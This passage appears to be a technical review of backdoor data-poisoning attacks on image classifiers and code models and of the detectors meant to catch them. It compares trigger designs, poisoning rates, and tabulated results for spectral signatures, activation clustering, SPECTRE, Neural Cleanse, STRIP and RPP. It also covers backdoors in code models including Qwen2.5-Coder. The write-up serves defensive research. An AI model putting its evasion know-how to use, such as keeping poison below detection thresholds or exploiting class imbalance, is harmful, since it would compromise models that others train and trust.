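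Transformers, which do not rely mainly on small repeated filters, were also less susceptible. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 50 and 36 percent of the time on two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 89 to 99 percent on four convolutional networks. With 100 poisoned images, the transformers' rates rose to 76 and 54 percent. *Checkerboard* suggests that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn either the ordinary task or the trigger. In support of this, the attack's success rate was 79 percent on a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-100, close to the 82 and 85 percent on two pretrained convolutional networks.

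Although the trigger was separable in pixels, spectral signatures, a defense that looks for outliers among the learned representations of each class, found none of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. It wrongly flagged 15 percent of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 19 percent on ImageNet-100.

### Triggers that use an existing boundary

Zeng and colleagues introduced Narcissus in 2022. The attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data to stand in for the victim's model, then looks for a single small perturbation that makes the surrogate more confident in the target class. Huynh and colleagues call the approach "quite similar to adversarial attack".

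It is less clear how far the Narcissus trigger crosses a clean boundary by itself. In *Checkerboard*'s experiments with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the trigger succeeded only 0.53 percent of the time. A trigger that already fooled clean networks should have succeeded much more often, however little the network learned from the poison. At the strength used in those experiments, Narcissus seems to push images toward the target class without moving many of them across the boundary.

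COMBAT, the attack of Huynh and colleagues, replaces the single perturbation with a generator network that produces a different faint pattern for each image. The attacker trains the generator and the surrogate in turn, and the surrogate learns from data that contain the current poison. The objective has three parts:

- the surrogate should assign triggered images to the target class
- the pattern should be small
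- a separate clean network should still classify triggered images correctly.

Huynh and colleagues added the last part, a penalty, because the generator otherwise learned adversarial noise that worked without any poisoning. They measured the penalty's effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing results with and without it, using either 2,500 poisoned images or none.

| Victim network | No penalty, clean model | No penalty, poisoned model | With penalty, clean model | With penalty, poisoned model |
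|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 91% | 95% | 7% | 98% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93% | 94% | 14% | 99% |
| VGG13 | 80% | 93% | 5% | 97% |

Without the penalty, poisoning half of the target class adds as little as one percentage point to the success the trigger has without poisoning. In practice, this is an adversarial attack with some unnecessary poisoning. With the penalty, nearly all the success comes from the poison. COMBAT as published is a mixed case because the attacker uses models to find the trigger, as for a boundary-crossing trigger, but deliberately avoids crossing a clean model's boundary. The penalty also made the poisoned models slightly more vulnerable, which fits the argument that if a trigger already points at the target class, the training images that carry it are too easy for the network to learn much from them.

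Eminence, the attack in *The Eminence in Shadow*, aims for the sparse region between classes. If φ is the feature extractor of a surrogate and T adds the trigger, the attacker minimizes the average of

‖φ(T(x_i)) − φ(T(x_j))‖

over pairs of different images. This pulls the representations of all triggered images into one small cluster, whatever the images show. The poison then has to bring only that cluster into the target class.

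The objective depends only on the distances between triggered images, so a tight cluster in the middle of the "frog" class would satisfy it as well as an equally tight cluster between the classes. The paper argues that the cluster must form between the classes because the images come from all of them, but its proof assumes that the cluster's center is already close to the midpoint between every pair of classes.

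The type of trigger depends on where the cluster forms. If it is inside the target class, a clean model would already make the error the attacker wants. If it is between classes or inside another class, the clean-model success rate could be low even though the trigger ruins the model's predictions. The paper reports success rates only for poisoned models, so these rates do not distinguish the two cases.

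Eminence has a dirty-label version, in which the attacker relabels the triggered examples, and a clean-label version. The paper proves that the attack's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. The proof covers the dirty-label version and assumes that each poisoned example, on average, moves the decision boundary in the attacker's favor. The paper claims the same guarantee for the clean-label version without a separate proof.

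The second version of *The Eminence in Shadow*, dated December 17, 2025, gives the required poisoning rate as at most 0.01 percent. Its experiments use 0.01 percent, or five images in CIFAR-10. The abstract on the paper's web page gives the limit as below 0.1 percent. According to both versions of the abstract, competing attacks typically need 1 percent or more, although a table in the paper lists Narcissus at 0.05 percent.

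With correct labels and a surrogate like the victim's network, those five images gave a success rate of 99.8 percent on a ResNet-18. We can't conclude from so few images that the trigger works mostly by itself, because *Checkerboard* reached 74 percent with a single image, and its pattern has almost no effect on a clean model. Measuring the Eminence trigger on a clean model would show how well it works without poisoning.

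### Number of poisoned images

*Checkerboard* reports far higher success rates than competing attacks, but its main comparison used the small numbers of poisoned images that suit its pattern. It also held the other pixel-based attacks to its limit of 10 out of 255. A second comparison used 500 images and each attack's published settings. The table adds results from Huynh and colleagues, who tested three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 images and stronger triggers.

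| Attack | 20 images, limit of 10/255 | 25 images, stronger triggers | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.4% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 47.9% | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | 6.1% | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | not tested | 100% |

The checkerboard pattern in the last column had the same limit as Narcissus and COMBAT in the middle column, 16 out of 255. SIG failed in the middle column even at 25 out of 255, though it nearly caught up when given enough images. COMBAT's 6.1 percent in the first column is about its success rate on a clean model, so 20 images at that strength seem to have had no effect on the network.

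Results for the same attack also vary between papers. Huynh and colleagues measured 69 percent for SIG with 2,500 images, less than *Checkerboard* found with 500. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports 39.1 percent for Narcissus with five images. The number of poisoned images a fixed pattern needs can range from very few to thousands, depending on how good the pattern is, so these results do not support a general rule that either kind of trigger needs fewer.

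### Knowledge and transfer

The attacks differ much more clearly in what the attacker has to know. To construct a checkerboard, the attacker needs only to know that the victim classifies photographs and to have some target-class images to put it on. Generating the checkerboard poison took less than a tenth of a second, whereas generating poison for attacks that use surrogates or heavy optimization, including Narcissus and COMBAT, generally took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

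Boundary-crossing triggers also require data that resemble the victim's, but a small amount can be enough. Eminence succeeded about 90 percent of the time with a surrogate data set 5 percent the size of the victim's training set.

A fixed pattern does not have to transfer between models, because the attacker did not derive it from one. It can still fail if the victim's network is slow to learn it, as with the small transformers. A boundary-crossing trigger works on another network only if both networks have similar weaknesses, which they often do. For example, the unpenalized COMBAT trigger, which the attacker had optimized on a ResNet, fooled a clean VGG13 80 percent of the time.

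The published COMBAT trigger depends on transfer in a different way, since the victim must learn from the poison much as the surrogate did. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87 percent on a vision transformer. It reached 23 percent on a set of 13,000 larger images but was almost perfect on more than 160,000 face photographs. Huynh and colleagues attribute the low figure to the small training set, and *Checkerboard* explains its own weak transformer results the same way.

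Eminence depended less on the architecture. With triggers optimized on a ResNet-34, its clean-label version succeeded between 87 and 98 percent of the time on three kinds of transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, convolutional networks lost between 2 and 8 percentage points of clean accuracy. That is a lot for ten poisoned images out of 100,000, so some other difference in training may have contributed.

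### Visibility

Neither kind of trigger has to be visible. Fixed patterns range from a yellow square to a checkerboard that changes each pixel by at most 4 percent of the full brightness range. COMBAT and Narcissus limited their pixel changes to the same size. The checkerboard can be faint because photographs contain so little variation of that kind, whereas networks' sensitivity to small changes in certain directions allows a boundary-crossing trigger to be faint.

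A program can still easily detect a faint trigger. Huynh and colleagues tested COMBAT against a detector that looks for unusual fine detail in images. Before they smoothed the trigger, the detector caught every poisoned image on all three data sets. Afterwards it caught between 16 and 34 percent.

### What remains without the poison

If a defender removes every poisoned image and retrains the network, a fixed-pattern trigger falls back to its clean-model success rate, which is at most 5.2 percent for the checkerboard. The unpenalized COMBAT trigger would still work about 91 percent of the time on a network like the surrogate, so the defender could easily conclude, wrongly, that some of the poison was still in the training set. Huynh and colleagues note that standard defenses against adversarial examples can help against this trigger.

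## Detecting poison as a statistical outlier

A defender can use distribution-based detection to find poisoned images and remove them before retraining. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the poison has to change something measurable within its class. Most methods measure how the examples of a class vary around their average.

### What poison adds to the covariance of a class

Suppose a fraction e of the examples with the target label are poisoned. The clean examples have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the poisoned ones have mean μ + Δ and, for simplicity, the same covariance. The mean of the whole class is then μ + eΔ. Relative to this mean, the clean examples are centered at −eΔ and the poisoned ones at (1 − e)Δ.

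A group's spread around a point other than its own mean is its covariance plus the outer product of the offset with itself. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives the covariance of the whole class:

(1 − e)(Σ + e² ΔΔᵀ) + e(Σ + (1 − e)² ΔΔᵀ) = Σ + e(1 − e) ΔΔᵀ.

The poison therefore adds a variance of e(1 − e)‖Δ‖² along Δ and nothing in directions at right angles to it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, and a defender can run it without knowing which examples are poisoned. It finds the poison only if the added term is large enough to make Δ the main direction of variation. Suppose the largest clean variance in any direction is 1, and the clean variance along Δ, which is one of the principal axes of the clean data, is 0.1. The condition is then

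0.1 + e(1 − e)‖Δ‖² > 1.

| Poisoned share of the class | Shift needed | Same shift in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 6 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 30 |
| 0.4% (20 images in 5,000) | 15 | 48 |

With 10 percent of the class poisoned, a shift of 3 puts the two groups more than nine standard deviations apart, so they barely overlap. The first principal component would still lie in a different direction, along which the groups look alike. Detection therefore depends on the poisoned share as well as on the distance between the groups.

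### Spectral signatures

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The name refers to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the list of variances along its principal directions. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute the learned representation R(x) of every training example.
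2. For each label, subtract the average representation R̂ and find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
3. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
4. From each class, remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
5. Retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

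‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/e,

where neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Some cutoff then misses less than a share e of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags less than a share e of the clean ones. With σ² = 1, the shift has to be at least 7.7 when 10 percent of the class is poisoned and 39 when 0.4 percent is. These distances are longer than those in the table because the theorem covers distributions of any shape and guarantees a usable cutoff, not just a useful direction. The guarantee is still modest, since at its limit half of the flagged examples could be clean.

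Tran and colleagues tested their outlier detection method on 18 backdoors in a ResNet. For each, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single colored pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most 7. With 250, it missed 57 in the worst case and at most 24 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than on a clean model.

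The method inevitably produces false alarms because it removes the same number of examples from every class, whether or not that class is poisoned. If the defender expects 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes. Even if it catches all the poison, it discards 3,500 clean images, or 7 percent of the training set. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed between 92 and 93 percent.

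The separation appeared in the learned representations but not in the raw pixels. The same procedure failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the images, even with the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around turned off. Altering one pixel changes a photograph of a bird far less than such photographs differ from each other. Training on the poisoned data favors amplifying that pixel, because it predicts the label so well. In the representations of the "cat" class, adding poisoned car images raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

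A class can also contain natural subgroups, which the same formula describes. Two equally large subgroups add a quarter of their squared distance to the variance, whereas poison making up 0.4 percent of the class adds only 0.4 percent of its squared distance. To produce as much variation, the poison would have to lie about eight times as far from the clean examples as the subgroups lie from each other. In their published reviews of the paper, two reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) raised this problem and asked what an attacker who knew about the defense might do. The published paper includes a test that merges cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The method found every poisoned car labelled as a pet, but the number of poisoned images was at least 5 percent of the number in one original class, and a car is quite unlike both animals. The paper does not test the method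 against an attacker who tries to evade it.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which looks for two groups instead of one unusual direction. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the activations of its last hidden layer and sorts them by label. For each label, the method reduces the activations to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centers and moves the centers until the assignments stop changing.

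The argument is that the network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. It recognizes the features of a speed-limit sign in the real one, and the features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the poisoned one. This argument depends on the poisoned images being mislabeled, since a poisoned image that really belongs to the target class has no features of another class unless the attacker adds them.

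K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender also has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested three ways of deciding:

- Retrain the network without one cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it assigns most of them to some other class, they are probably poisoned.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. In their tests, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, whereas a class with 15 percent poison usually split 85/15.
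- Calculate the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

They found retraining the most reliable, although it is also the most expensive.

On handwritten digits with 10 percent of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned groups with 99.97 percent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6 percent, little better than chance, which rose to 90.8 percent when a third of each class was poisoned. The method also made no errors on traffic signs with a sticker or on film reviews with a made-up signature at the end. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class hardly affected the results. All of these attacks used false labels and at least 10 percent poison, and on the traffic signs the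 researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor with less.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means with two clusters can separate the poison perfectly on digits and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is perceptible, but not in many other cases. It also describes replacing k-means with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can determine the number of clusters as well.

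### SPECTRE and the value of rescaling

PCA prefers directions in which clean data already vary a lot, so it can overlook a large shift in a low-variance direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that poison commonly lies in such directions in real representations. Their remedy is whitening, which multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2) so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The covariance of the whole class then has a variance of

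1 + e(1 − e) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

in the direction of the whitened shift, and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. As with triggers in the two-class plane, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is the squared length of the shift in clean standard deviations.

In the worked example, suppose the shift is 3 and 0.4 percent of the examples are poisoned. Before whitening, the variance along the shift is 0.136, far below the largest clean variance of 1. After whitening, it is 1.36, and the variance in every other direction is at most 1. In a real sample of 5,000 examples in 100 dimensions, noise alone would raise the largest measured variance to about 1.3, so the poison would only just stand out.

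The defender doesn't know Σ, the covariance of the clean examples alone. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows formally that the covariance of the whole class can't replace it, because whitening with that covariance gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the one that contains the poison. PCA then finds the poison's direction only by luck, and a filter based on it can leave the data with a larger share of poison than before. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards extreme examples until the remaining ones vary roughly as a Gaussian sample should.

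The last step is a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). If h is a whitened representation and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened representations, its score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

When α is 0, the score measures an example's total distance from the center and treats all directions equally. When α is very large, it counts only the main direction, as spectral signatures do. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives most weight to directions with excess variance without relying on a single one.

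Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images in the target class. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. The table shows how many of the removed images were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel, false labels | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| Single pixel, false labels | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
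| Single pixel, false labels | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Faint stripes, false labels | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint stripes, false labels | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Corner patches, correct labels, perturbed carriers | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Corner patches, correct labels, perturbed carriers | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

Activation clustering performed badly even though the comparison supplied the identity of the cluster that contained more poison. The sharp drop in the performance of spectral signatures between 500 and 125 poisoned images is what the covariance formula predicts when the variance added by the poison falls below the largest clean variance. With 125 single-pixel images, spectral signatures removed only clean images, which raised the attack success rate from 63 to 83 percent.

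An ablation confirms that the robust estimate matters. With 125 images poisoned by a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE's score found none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust covariance. The 51 are probably images far from the center overall, because the score can measure little besides total distance when every direction has the same variance.

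SPECTRE can't estimate the covariance in all 4,096 dimensions of the representation from about 5,000 images, so it first projects the representations onto their leading principal directions. Keeping too few directions may discard the poison, while keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable. No fixed number worked for every attack, so the method chooses the number that leaves the strongest outliers. It identifies the target class the same way, and was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33 percent.

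The results depend on which classes the attacker chooses. Hayase and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures found between 195 and 491 of them. SPECTRE found at least 118 of 125 in every pair. It did worse when the poisoned images were divided among three pixels, which spreads the added variance over several directions, and found at most one of the 125 in three of the nine pairs. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the two groups before the layer they examined.

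### Detectors that probe the trained model

Other detectors test how the trained model responds to altered inputs and do not need the training set.

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. An ordinary class should need a large pattern, because the pattern has to override everything else in the image. A target class should need a much smaller one, because the model has already learned to respond to the trigger. The defender flags a class if its pattern is unusually small compared with the median for all classes. Because the method flags classes rather than training examples, it does not identify which images to remove. Hayase and colleagues point out that it also depends on the trigger being small and fails on triggers that make large changes.

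*STRIP* (2019) checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with many clean images and measures the entropy of the predicted classes. Blending normally makes predictions vary, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class, so unusually low entropy suggests a triggered input. The paper measures how often STRIP rejects clean inputs and how often it misses triggered ones, and allows slightly more of the first error to reduce the second. However, *MISA* (2021) found that blending destroyed some triggers in the main part of a traffic sign, and the triggered inputs then had higher entropy than the clean ones. No entropy threshold could separate the two groups in those cases.

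### How the methods perform in recent tests

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested all of these methods except SPECTRE, along with one that looks for inactive neurons. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, after adding a white square to the corner of 10 percent of the images and giving those images false labels. Only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors. When Pandey and Ye reduced the networks' weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the computation models need, Neural Cleanse failed too, while the attacks still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

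Pandey and Ye gave activation clustering and spectral signatures only clean reference images. Both methods look for poisoned examples in a data set, so their failure here is little evidence against either. The result for Neural Cleanse is more informative. On the original CIFAR-10 network, the pattern it reconstructed for the target class had a size of 216, against a median of 282. On the 8-bit network, the patterns for all classes had exactly the same size, 27.9, which suggests that the search had stopped working. A defender with the original weights can avoid this by running the test before compressing the model. Pandey and Ye do not report how often the detectors flag a clean network.

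#### Chest X-rays and CIFAR-10

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) provides a fairer test of the two outlier methods. Tamang applied both to poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and a set of small chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The attack again used a white square and false labels. Its average success rate over five training runs was at least 92 percent at every poisoning rate.

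The table gives the share of poisoned images that activation clustering flagged and the AUROC for spectral signatures. The AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image has a higher outlier score than a random clean one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Data and poisoning rate (whole set) | Poisoned share of target class | Clustering, detection rate | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
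|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The last column gives the maximum possible AUROC, calculated from the class sizes. Tamang replaced each outlier score with its rank within the class, so every clean class also has images with high ranks. This keeps the AUROC below 1 even if all the poisoned images rank above all the clean ones in the target class. On the X-rays, spectral signatures almost reached the maximum, so the apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes mostly from the scoring method rather than worse separation.

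The spectral method does fail on CIFAR-10 at 10 percent poisoning. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the covariance derivation suggests a reason. When half of the class is poisoned, the clean examples center on −Δ/2 and the poisoned ones on Δ/2, equally far from the mean. The poison's direction is easier to find at this share than at any other, but the score squares the distance from the mean, so both groups get about the same scores. The method therefore works only if the poison is a minority of the class.

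Activation clustering failed for a different reason. To avoid false alarms, Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35 percent of the class. No cluster was that small, so it flagged nothing, even though the clusters may have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones well. A defender could have caught this attack by counting labels, because the target class had grown to 10,000 images while the other nine averaged about 4,400.

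On unpoisoned X-rays, clustering raised no false alarms in any of the five runs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it raised none in three runs but flagged 3.5 and 3.0 percent of all images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang doesn't know the cause. Natural subgroups that split unevenly would produce this pattern.

Combining the methods did not solve these problems. In one X-ray run at 5 percent poison, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. Counting only the images that spectral signatures also flagged reduced this to 145, because that method flagged only the top 10 percent of the 1,449 images in the class.

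#### Models of computer code

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made the models give the same description whenever the code contained a trigger. The trigger was the same piece of useless code each time ("fixed"), useless code generated from a grammar ("grammatical"), or variables renamed to suit each program ("adaptive"). Without a defense, all the attacks succeeded every time, even with 1 percent of the training data poisoned.

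For code, researchers usually score outliers along the ten leading directions instead of one. Le and colleagues compared this default with 27 other settings, removing the outliers and retraining the model each time. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Default setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
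| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the default settings already reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero. Le and colleagues chose the best settings after measuring the attack success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The results with those settings therefore show what the method could achieve, not what a defender should expect.

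The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1 percent, the attack's average success rate was 11 percent in settings with ten or more directions, compared with 98 percent in settings with three or fewer. At 5 and 10 percent, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The covariance formula predicts the result at 1 percent. A small amount of poison adds too little variance to produce one of the leading directions, so the defender has to use more directions to find it.

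These defenses discard a lot of clean code. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the best settings that removed 15 percent of the data left a training set that was at least 99.67 percent clean. This means they removed between 94 and 97 percent of the poisoned examples, along with about 11 percent of the clean ones. The detection rate alone did not determine whether the backdoor survived. The backdoor's success rate was still 28 percent after 97 percent of the fixed-trigger examples were removed, but it was zero after 94 percent of the adaptive ones were removed. Across all settings, the success rate after retraining correlated only weakly with the share of poison removed, and the purity of the remaining data was a better predictor.

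Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1 percent of the data poisoned. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the success rate, from 25 to 12.5 percent for the adaptive trigger and from 100 to 50 percent for the grammatical one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. Such round percentages suggest the test used very few triggered examples.

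## Are visible triggers easy to detect?

A photograph with a bright sticker pasted on it looks altered, so it seems natural that a program would notice the alteration too. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A visible trigger is a large change to the input.
2. A large change moves an example far from clean examples with the same label.
3. An example that is far away in the input is also far away in the learned representation.
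4. A detector finds examples that are far away.

Each premise has some support, but the conclusion follows only if all four hold for the same trigger. A yellow square is easy to see because it changes many pixels by a lot. A bright dot in the corner of a handwritten digit image gives that pixel a value it has in no clean image. Tran and colleagues found that a network can amplify even a one-pixel trigger enough for spectral signatures to detect it.

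### A size threshold for detection

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to proving the whole argument. In *RPP*, they give a trigger size above which, they argue, their method is certain to detect a poisoned example. The defender first trains a preliminary network on the untrusted data, then makes three copies of each training image and adds random noise to them. For each copy, the defender finds the largest change in any class's predicted probability, and the average of these three changes is the image's score. A trigger that the network has learned keeps producing the target class despite the noise, so poisoned images should have low scores. The defender also scores 100 images known to be clean and flags every training image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest of them.

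According to the theorem, detection is certain if the length of the trigger δ satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ σ [ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄) ].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class, and ζ is an upper bound on that image's score. p̄ is an upper bound on the probability that the network assigns the same image to the target class when the image has noise but no trigger. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

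The proof assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image. Lin and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, and it held for at least 99.6 percent of triggered images.

The weak point is elsewhere. The printed proof shows that a triggered image's score is at least

p − Φ( Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

For a short trigger this limit is high, so the method can't flag the image. For a long trigger the limit drops toward zero or below, which allows the low score that detection requires but doesn't force it. The proof therefore gives a minimum size for triggers that RPP can detect, but doesn't guarantee that it detects larger ones. The threshold can't be a guarantee of detection, because knowing less about the network would then extend the guarantee to more triggers. With σ = 1, p = 0.99 and ζ = 0.49, loosening the bound p̄ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the threshold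 from 1.28 to 0.52.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Lin and colleagues poisoned 0.3 percent of a set of handwritten digits with triggers of various lengths and tested detection whenever the attack success rate was above 50 percent.

| Trigger length | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 52% | 91% |
| Poisoned images found | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 73% | 97% |
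| Clean images flagged | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4% | 8% |

Longer triggers were easier to find, but the network had also learned them better, so either could explain the easier detection in this experiment. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used triggers shorter than 0.8 and raised the poisoning rate to 10 percent, which kept the attack success rate above 90 percent. RPP still found 99.7 percent of the poisoned images, though it also flagged 16 percent of the clean ones. Detection therefore seems to depend more on how well the network has learned the trigger than on the trigger's size. Detection on CIFAR-10 also improved during training, from 88 percent after 20 passes through the data to 98.5 percent after 100, while the attack success rate rose from 83 to 99 percent.

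The RPP results are weak evidence about visibility. Most of the tests required the trigger pattern to have a length of at least 0.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image reaches that length by changing each value by about 4 out of 255, which few people would notice. The attack that Lin and colleagues call "BadNets" also used a chessboard pattern instead of the usual patch. Finally, RPP tests whether the network's prediction is unusually stable, not how far an image lies from clean ones, so even perfect results would leave the second and third premises untested.

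RPP also raises more false alarms than it should in theory. With 100 clean reference images, the calculated limit is 6 percent, but on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, RPP flagged between 3 and 20 percent of clean images, depending on the attack. This may be because the preliminary network had trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images, which would make its predictions for the inspected images more stable.

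### Visible changes and large changes

Whether a visible trigger counts as large depends on how its size is measured. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a single bright dot on a black background has a Euclidean length of at most 1. The faint checkerboard from *Checkerboard*, which changes each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 10 out of 255, is harder to see but has a length of about 2.2. The dot is larger when size is measured by the largest change to any one pixel. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is an extreme example of a change that nobody would notice but that has a large length, since pixel values change along every edge in the picture.

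Even a large trigger may not make an image unusual. In the two-class plane of Wang and colleagues, moving a target-class example three units horizontally puts it only 1.7 standard deviations from the center of its class, while moving it the same distance vertically puts it 4.2 away. Photographs of people already vary a great deal in glasses, hats, lighting and pose, so an attacker who adds a pair of glasses makes a large, visible change in a direction in which clean data also vary.

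### Four cases

The table compares a person, a program that examines pixels and a program that examines learned representations. "Measured" means an experiment tested this kind of trigger or a similar one, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the geometry or from common sense.

| Poisoned training images | Human inspector | Pixel-level detector | Representation-level detector |
|---|---|---|---|
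| Visible patch, false labels | Notices patch and label (inferred) | Usually misses a small patch on photographs (measured) | Finds most if the poison is a large enough share of the class (measured) |
| Visible natural object, correct labels | Sees the object, probably accepts it (inferred) | Misses it (measured only on test photographs) | Depends on what else the class contains (inferred) |
| Faint pattern in a low-variance direction, correct labels, many images | Misses it (measured for a similar trigger) | Finds it by examining fine detail (measured for a similar trigger) | Depends on the detector (measured for related triggers) |
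| The same pattern on 20 images | Misses it (inferred) | Finds it by examining fine detail (inferred) | Spectral signatures find none (measured) |

#### A visible patch on mislabelled images

The claim that visible triggers are easy to detect is strongest for small visible patches, the case people usually have in mind. Even so, spectral signatures and activation clustering both worked much better on learned representations than on raw pixels, where a small patch adds little to the variation within a class.

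How well poisoned images can be detected from a model's representations also depends on the relative sizes of the classes. Lin and colleagues tested two such methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, on CIFAR-10 with their false-label chessboard attack. When all the classes were the same size, the methods found 93 and 98 percent of the poisoned images. When the target class was 200 times as large as each of the others, they found 0.1 percent and none. The trigger was the same in both cases, so how visible it was cannot explain the drop. RPP, which tests each image separately, still found 83 percent with the larger target class.

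#### A visible object on correctly labelled images

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, used everyday objects as triggers. These were sunglasses and a fake beard in face recognition, and a tennis ball and a phone in animal photographs. As a baseline, they added the object to images amounting to 10 percent of the target class (for the animals, by pasting in a picture of it) and kept the correct labels. The attack success rate was at most 0.1 percent for all four objects. When they instead gave the target label to real photographs of the source class with the object, the rate was 56 to 100 percent.

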